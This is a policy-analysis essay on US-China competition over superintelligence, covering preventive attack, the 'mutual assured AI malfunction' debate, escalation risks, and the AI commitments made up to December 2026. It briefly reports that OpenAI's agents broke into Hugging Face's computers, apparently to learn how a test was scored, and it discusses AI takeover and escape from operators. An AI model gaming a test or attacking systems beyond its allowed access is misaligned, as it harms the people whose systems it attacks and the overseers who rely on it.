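There are reasons to doubt that this would happen. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote before ChatGPT, and their argument depends mostly on AIs with unlimited goals, whereas today's models usually work on limited tasks. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently just to find out how a test was scored, so an AI can attack someone without planning to rule the world.

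*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) questions another common assumption, that a capable AI will try to improve itself. An AI that built a stronger successor might lose control of it, just as humans might lose control of the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger recognise this problem but expect the AI to look for a solution. A superintelligence might also gain more from trading than from fighting, though nobody knows whether it would. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a model in which rational agents trade for as long as they gain more from trade than from taking resources by force.

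### Why a state might not build one for war

Civilian customers pay far more for frontier AI than armies do. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion in early 2025 to nearly $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Its whole Pentagon contract was worth less than half a percent of the May 2026 figure. A developer with such customers has a strong financial reason to train its models for programming and office work first.

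Commercial funding makes a military project unnecessary, but a government that wants one could still pursue it. Fortune calls Anthropic's profits fragile and describes the leading AI companies as burning tens of billions of dollars a year. If investors stopped funding a developer, a government could gain control of it by rescuing it. The United States could also afford its own project, since its yearly defence budget is larger than the total that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

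Staff could refuse to take part, as thousands of Google employees did over Project Maven in 2018. The original Manhattan Project suggests that few would refuse if they feared an enemy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Refusal will also matter less as AI systems take over more of the research, because a developer will need fewer people.

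The strongest reason not to build a superintelligence specifically for war is that a general one could probably do the same work. Armies spend much of their time moving supplies, repairing engines, translating documents and writing software, and companies need the same skills. A superintelligence with these skills could probably learn to plan a campaign with a little more training. A government in a hurry would do better to let its companies finish a general system and then adapt it, as the Pentagon and the PLA already do with today's models. That would make a superintelligence built for war less likely, without reducing the chance that an army uses a general one.

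## Sabotage and preventive attack between rivals

A government that expects its rival to build a superintelligence first may try to stop the project before it knows what the system is for. Political scientists call an attack preventive if the attacker acts because it expects to be weaker later, and pre-emptive if it thinks the enemy is about to strike. Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't.

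### Why a state might strike first

War is so destructive that two governments can usually do better by bargaining. Bargaining is harder when one side's power is growing fast, because nothing will hold that side to a deal once it is strong enough to break it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

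In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, a much larger industrial power, after an American oil embargo threatened to cripple the Japanese navy. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. But leaders often decide against preventive attacks, as American officials did after considering strikes on China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test in 1964.

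A preventive attack makes sense to a government only if it sees the shift in power coming, has some way to stop it, and thinks that waiting would be worse. As a rough rule, it will prefer to attack when

s × d × V > w × L

Here d is the chance that the rival will gain permanent dominance if it is not attacked, s is the chance that an attack would prevent this, and w is the chance that the attack would start a major war. V is the harm of being dominated and L is the harm of the war.

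For example, a government might consider war twice as bad as domination and put d at 30%, s at 50% and w at 10%. An attack would then prevent 0.15V of expected harm but add 0.2V, so the government waits. If a spy's report raises its estimate of d to 50%, the expected harm prevented rises to 0.25V and the government attacks, even if the report is wrong.

The leading country might also attack to protect a monopoly on AGI. The trailing country might prefer espionage to an attack. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results, and put them to better use.

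### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could make the rivalry over AI more stable. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. The paper describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could still destroy the other in retaliation.

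Rivals would have reason to act against a superintelligence project because its owner could use the system to dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If the project continued, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the owner a chance to back down.

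Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the means and the motive to sabotage rivals' AI projects. They want governments to make the situation more stable by discussing which projects they consider intolerable, accepting inspections, and not fortifying data centres so heavily that rivals think only war could stop the work there. Governments would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of putting likely targets near civilians to make an attacker fear a bigger war.

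In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The table compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence on four basic requirements.

| Requirement | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors can see missiles coming | Satellites can see a data centre but not what its computers are doing |
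| Clear threshold | A launch | AI takes over research gradually |
| Ability to hit | Retaliation would almost certainly devastate the attacker | Sabotage might only delay the project |
| Limited escalation | Fear of retaliation prevents the first attack | The sabotage could itself start a war |

### Detection and thresholds

A data centre's cooling units show roughly how much compute it has, but not whether the computers are serving customers or designing a new model. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread their work over many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will readily spy on foreign AI projects and that governments could add inspections. In a later review, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely, since the projects' security probably can't keep Chinese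 spies out. But influential people in China, Delaney notes, seem more likely than Americans to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not believe the evidence it has.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, finds a circular argument in the plan for inspections. Governments would use the threat of sabotage to obtain them, but without inspections they couldn't tell when a rival had done something that justified sabotage. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt work on superintelligence.)

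Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help as the threshold for an attack. A developer could approach this so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and it is hard to say what share should alarm China. Abecassis also thinks the threshold comes too late, because fully automated research might produce a superintelligence before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most forecasts, this would take months or years.

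They also argue that a vague threshold can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. However, anyone who attacks a power grid knows the act is hostile, while an AI company that automates another part of its research may not realize it has alarmed a foreign government.

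Abecassis would set the threshold earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these much more easily. But the United States and China already have huge data centres, so they would have to give up something they own, along with some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy targets because data centres are hard to hide, most companies' security is lax and the chip supply is fragile. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay projects, since developers can rebuild or return to an earlier version of a model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have damaged. In the tabletop exercises he describes, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides. He had not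 yet seen sabotage stop AI development in an exercise, though he admits the sample was small.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage or attack would stop a government from trying to build superintelligence. A government that ignored the threat would risk losing only the project it would have to give up by obeying. If superintelligence were worth 100 times the cost of trying to build it, a government would have reason to try even with a 2% chance of success.

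Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful even if it failed to stop a project. The developer would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. They doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences. Their point about slowing the developer is close to Abecassis's view that sabotage gains time. The extra time is valuable only if governments use it to reach an agreement or make AI safer.

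Doubts about whether sabotage would work weaken MAIM as a deterrent, but they also make attacking less tempting. If s in the earlier example fell from 50% to 20%, the government would wait even if it thought its rival was 90% likely to dominate. Leaving data centres exposed, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, raises s. This makes peace more likely only if it also deters both sides from starting the most threatening projects.

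### Keeping an attack small

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than find out whether an attack on an AI project would provoke such a response. Better computer security could make this problem worse. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would depend on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

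Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. This would be hard to settle in a crisis, because Washington would probably describe its own project as defensive and Chinese sabotage as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor intelligence is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right about this, since China could attack an American project even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

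The victim might also blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because sabotage stops the project whoever carries it out. But the victim will want to retaliate against someone. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. If Russia sabotaged an American project and Washington blamed China, the two leading AI powers could end up fighting each other.

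Some of MAIM's critics propose alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, so that the United States can avoid disaster however quickly AGI arrives. They argue that better protection reduces the temptation to attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. Spare capacity and backups may be less alarming than a fortified data centre, because they help a country recover without making one secretive project impossible to stop.

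### How likely an attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could tempt states into war to gain its advantages or deny them to rivals. It identifies the factors that create pressure for a preventive attack, applies them to AGI, and argues that the danger depends heavily on what leaders believe AGI can do.

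According to Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, government advisers who explain how powerful AGI could be may give a leader a reason to attack, but keeping leaders ignorant seems reckless too. Mueller advises a country that is ahead to avoid overselling AGI's military potential, but American officials who talk about winning a race for "Super Intelligence" are doing roughly the opposite.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

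Mueller expects major wars to remain the easiest conflicts to deter because the losses they would cause are obvious. A small covert attack looks cheaper and safer, so it is more likely than an open strike on a data centre. It could still grow into a war if the victim discovered it and retaliated.

### The case for getting to AGI faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the collection that faster progress could make relations steadier. She thinks the greatest danger is in the long period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals can do or what would make them fight. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

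In her account, AGI could help governments predict how others would react to sanctions or a blockade. If American and Chinese systems produced similar forecasts, the two governments would be less likely to misread each other. She assumes that each side can observe roughly how far the other has progressed, for instance from published tests and the amount of compute it uses. She admits that a state might gain by hiding its progress while its rival was open about its own, and that AI errors could build up and cause escalation.

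Racing to shorten a dangerous period reduces the total risk of war only if it doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. If the chance of war were 1% a year, the total chance would be about 18% over 20 years and 5% over five years. If racing raised the yearly chance to 4%, the total over five years would also be about 18%.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote the next chapter, thinks speed does make things worse. The Cold War became more stable only after years of diplomacy and new thinking about deterrence, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Kreps's case also depends on openness at least as much as on speed. A slower path with the same openness would keep many of the benefits she describes. Competition also gives companies and governments reasons to hide their progress.

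### How the rivalry could become a wider war

The two countries are already at odds over Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's processors. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Chinese leaders who feared an American superintelligence could see a blockade as a way to cut off its supply of new chips. But American data centres would keep their existing chips, so the United States would still have far more compute, and the shortage would hurt Chinese developers too. Mueller notes that even in a war that began for other reasons, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it.

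An AI race could also affect nuclear command. Rendall and colleagues fear that governments would let AI take part in launch decisions, which might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in charge. But even an unfounded fear that a rival's AI could disable its nuclear weapons might make a government quicker to use them. Hackers searching a military network for an AI project could accidentally cause this fear if the victim thought they were after its nuclear controls.

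Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The exchanges cancelled some of the trades afterwards, but a missile strike can't be undone. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. But leaders in those wars had time to decide, and Brundage thinks future leaders might not.

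### Wide and narrow gaps

If the gap between the two countries is wide, the one behind has the stronger reason to attack, because it can't expect to catch up through its own research. The leader has less reason to attack a rival that is far behind. But the country behind may have time to consider other options, such as stealing the leader's model. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article called the theft of model weights arguably a form of sabotage, since it reduces the leader's advantage.

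If the gap is narrow and progress is steady, neither side has much reason to think it will lose permanently. Wildeford and Delaney made this point in April 2025, when they estimated that China was about six months behind. The lag is now closer to three months. However, either side could attack. If each had an independent 10% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be 19%, which is higher than if only one side might attack and its chance were 15%.

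If AI research suddenly sped up, a lead of a few months could equal years of progress at the earlier pace, and a narrow gap would no longer be reassuring. The most dangerous time may therefore come when two countries are close and one believes the other is about to move far ahead. The country that fears falling behind would have perhaps three months to confirm its spies' reports, decide whether the change was permanent, and choose between sabotage, negotiation and waiting.

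## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the American Treasury secretary, they also agreed that humans should be involved in major military operations. None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

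| Date | Commitment | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Start government talks on AI | Announced | Announced |
| November 2024 | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Announced | Announced |
| September 2026 | Hold an AI dialogue, with a round in November | Announced | Announced |
| September 2026 | Open a channel for AI incidents | Announced | Announced |
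| September 2026 | Improve crisis communication between the armed forces | Announced | Announced |
| November 2026 | Involve humans in major military operations | Treasury secretary, in a television interview | Not in the official account of the meeting |

### The talks up to September 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, as China Daily (2023) reported. Officials held one round, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team in these earlier talks and treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance. It adds that China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had climate talks.

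In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which is fairly clear because using a nuclear weapon is a specific act. But it doesn't cover the warning systems a president relies on, so he could make the decision himself and still base it on a false alarm from an AI system.

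Trump revived the talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the official accounts of the summit and found that the two governments meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

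The September summit in Washington produced the most detailed commitments on AI so far. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical apart from the American use of "Super Intelligence". Both texts promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November (the American text has "by November") and a channel for incidents. CCTV's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese list of results, adds that the two armed forces will soon sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

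### The incident channel

Neither government has explained when it would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. If OpenAI's agents had broken into Alibaba's computers in July instead of Hugging Face's, the published text would have allowed Washington to call Beijing within an hour, after an investigation, or not at all. OpenAI would also have had to tell Washington about the break-in before any call.

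In a more specific agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and to give advance notice of some missile launches. A similar agreement on AI could require notice when an AI agent attacks foreign computers without orders, or when someone steals a copy of a dangerous model.

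A channel is also useful only if officials answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials may likewise not answer during an AI incident if they think a call would embarrass them or reveal how much they know.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of this work for Trump, has suggested more ambitious subjects for the dialogue, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 11 November he told a dinner in New York that he hoped to build a channel with China for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). He said this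 seven weeks after the summit that announced the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unsettled.

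The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It says Trump wanted more cooperation in fields including farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It doesn't mention military decisions or the round of the AI dialogue due that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase the Chinese account doesn't use.

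Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the next day and called it one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He may be right despite China's silence, since governments often leave things out of their accounts of meetings and Xi had accepted a similar rule for nuclear weapons two years earlier. But an understanding that only one side has described is weak, because China can later deny it or give a different account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work.

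The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for that meeting. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for Miami concerns tariffs. A joint text on human involvement would be a real advance, but neither government has announced one.

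### What "major" and "involved" leave open

Bessent gave three versions of the rule in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone choosing its route. He then gave two much narrower versions, first that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

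A nuclear strike is major, but a cyberattack that shuts down one city's power for a day might be major to the victim and minor to the attacker. The size of each action is also a poor guide when AI systems act quickly, because a thousand actions, each too minor to need human involvement, could add up to a large attack within minutes.

The word "launched" leaves another gap. If a general approves an air campaign on Monday and an AI system picks every target until Friday, a human was involved in the launch. "Involved" could also mean almost anything from choosing the targets to pressing a button. It could include an officer who has ten minutes to approve 300 targets, which allows two seconds for each.

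Neither military would have to change much to comply, because PLA doctrine and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already give human commanders a role. Bessent used "SI" to mean AI in general, so his remarks don't describe an agreement about superintelligence.

### Why nobody can check it yet

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person approved a strike. A drone that waits for human approval today could strike without it after a software update and look the same from outside. Each military also has a reason to keep an automatic mode ready, because an enemy can cut a weapon off from its operators by jamming communications.

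The two countries could make the rule somewhat easier to trust by exchanging their written procedures, defining a list of actions that always need a named officer's approval, and keeping records that inspectors could examine after an incident. But such records would reveal how quickly commanders decide and what information they use, which an enemy would want to know.

Even an unverified rule may help, because a Chinese or American officer who objected to a fully autonomous weapon could cite his own president's promise. Citing it would be easier in China if Beijing published it.

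### Why it does not limit a superintelligence

The understanding covers how armed forces use AI but doesn't restrict how developers train it. Either country could build a superintelligence, have it design new weapons and plan a war, and still comply as long as a human gave the order to attack. If the system were far better at planning than its operators, they might have no good way to judge the plan they were approving.

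It would not prevent a loss of control either, since an AI system that had escaped its operators would act without their approval. Xi's statement that AI must always stay under human control comes closer to addressing this danger. Taken literally, it would forbid building a system that nobody knew how to control. But it doesn't define control, set a test or give anyone the power to stop a project.

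Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both countries could therefore honour the understanding without slowing their development of AI.

### What a stronger agreement would need

A treaty that limited superintelligence would have to define what it forbids, let each side check the other's compliance, and set out how to respond to cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory.

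Several proposals call for stronger agreements on AI, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) and the philosopher William MacAskill's 2026 proposal for a convention. The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10²², and any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

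An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. A cluster of 16 H100s would therefore need about five years to reach the banned level. A secret cluster of 1,000 could reach it in a month. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger data centre, this larger cluster would use about two megawatts, little more than 1% of Horinger's power, so satellites that can find Horinger could easily miss the cluster.

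Inspectors would therefore have to track the chips themselves. New chips are fairly easy to count because very few factories can make them, but existing ones are harder. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China is more than five times the lower end, so American inspectors wouldn't know how many chips China ought to declare. China would also have to admit that its companies had broken American export rules, so an honest count might depend partly on an amnesty for smuggled chips.

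Satellite images are too imprecise to enforce a chip limit at a known site. If a treaty allowed 100,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, Cottier and Bye's estimate would be too uncertain to rule out a breach. Inspectors on site could count the chips in an afternoon, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. Training usually keeps thousands of chips working in step, a pattern inspectors might recognise from network traffic. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because much of the computation goes into generating answers, as it does when customers use the model.

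The response to a breach has to be quick, because during an intelligence explosion a country that cheated for three months before anyone noticed could gain years' worth of progress. A treaty could allow the other side to resume its own development, but that threat is weaker if the cheater is already far ahead. Regular inspections and an agreed period to explain suspicious results would also make a government less likely to respond to a false alarm with sabotage.

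### Better algorithms and limits on hardware

Any limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. For example, if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three every year, then after three years a training run within the limit could achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today.

The treaty could lower the limit to match. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² operations in three years. But the unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would then reach the limit in about ten weeks instead of five years, so inspectors would also have to monitor much smaller clusters, eventually including the computers in ordinary university departments.

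MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well. This would slow the erosion of hardware limits, but it is far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can have an idea without a data centre. Testing the idea at scale still takes compute, so control of large clusters would help. Hardware limits could allow some years for safety research and for developing better ways to check compliance, but they couldn't last for decades without control over research too.

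### Why the leader may refuse

A country that expects to win the AI race gives up more by accepting limits. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He argued that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, Anadolu Agency reports. Washington would have one vote among many in the General Assembly, whereas in talks with Beijing it can use its control of chips as leverage.

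How much each country loses also depends on the form of the limit. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, close to the present ratio. If both freeze or halve their compute, the ratio stays at seven to one. But under a common ceiling of 20 units, the United States would have to give up 50 while China could double its compute. A limit on the size of a single training run, like MIRI's, falls between these cases. Both countries could train equally large models, but the United States could train more of them and serve more customers.

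### Why a follower may see containment

Chinese commentators noticed this problem when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September. He also wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would have reduced China's access to chips and American models, while American companies slowed down by choice. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times article, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

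Another expert in the article, Li Yong, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. State media chose these experts, and Ma was wrong that no company would slow down, because OpenAI's pause had already begun when the article appeared. But his suspicion is reasonable. The same article cites House Speaker Mike Johnson, who ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. A Chinese official who heard both Amodei and Johnson could conclude that Americans wanted to stay ahead, even if they disagreed about how.

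*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (Guo Yan 郭言, 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, supports talks on keeping AI safe and controllable, preventing misuse and handling emergencies. It also complains about barriers to technology and trade. Beijing may therefore ask for looser chip controls in return for a limit on AI, and Washington would be reluctant to give up the controls that keep it ahead.

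China took a similar view of nuclear testing. In 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, Beijing denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It signed a complete test ban in 1996, less than two months after finishing its own tests. If it treated AI the same way, it would refuse a freeze while behind and become more interested after catching up.

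### When both would gain

A limit is easiest to accept when neither side has to give up an advantage. Neither president wants a computer to start a nuclear war, which helps explain why the nuclear commitment came first and why both governments published it. Terrorists with AI-designed viruses would also threaten both countries. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together."

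Washington and Beijing could both gain from a limit on superintelligence if each thought it might lose the race, or that the winner might lose control of the system. In some models of racing, fear of a large enough disaster makes restraint worthwhile. A close race makes a limit more attractive because neither government can be confident of winning, but it also makes cheating more tempting because a small gain could decide the outcome.

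A country that expects its lead to shrink has good reason to negotiate early, while it still has something to trade. Chinese models are only about three months behind American ones, which gives Washington a reason to seek a deal soon, but it could also justify waiting because the American lead in compute is growing.
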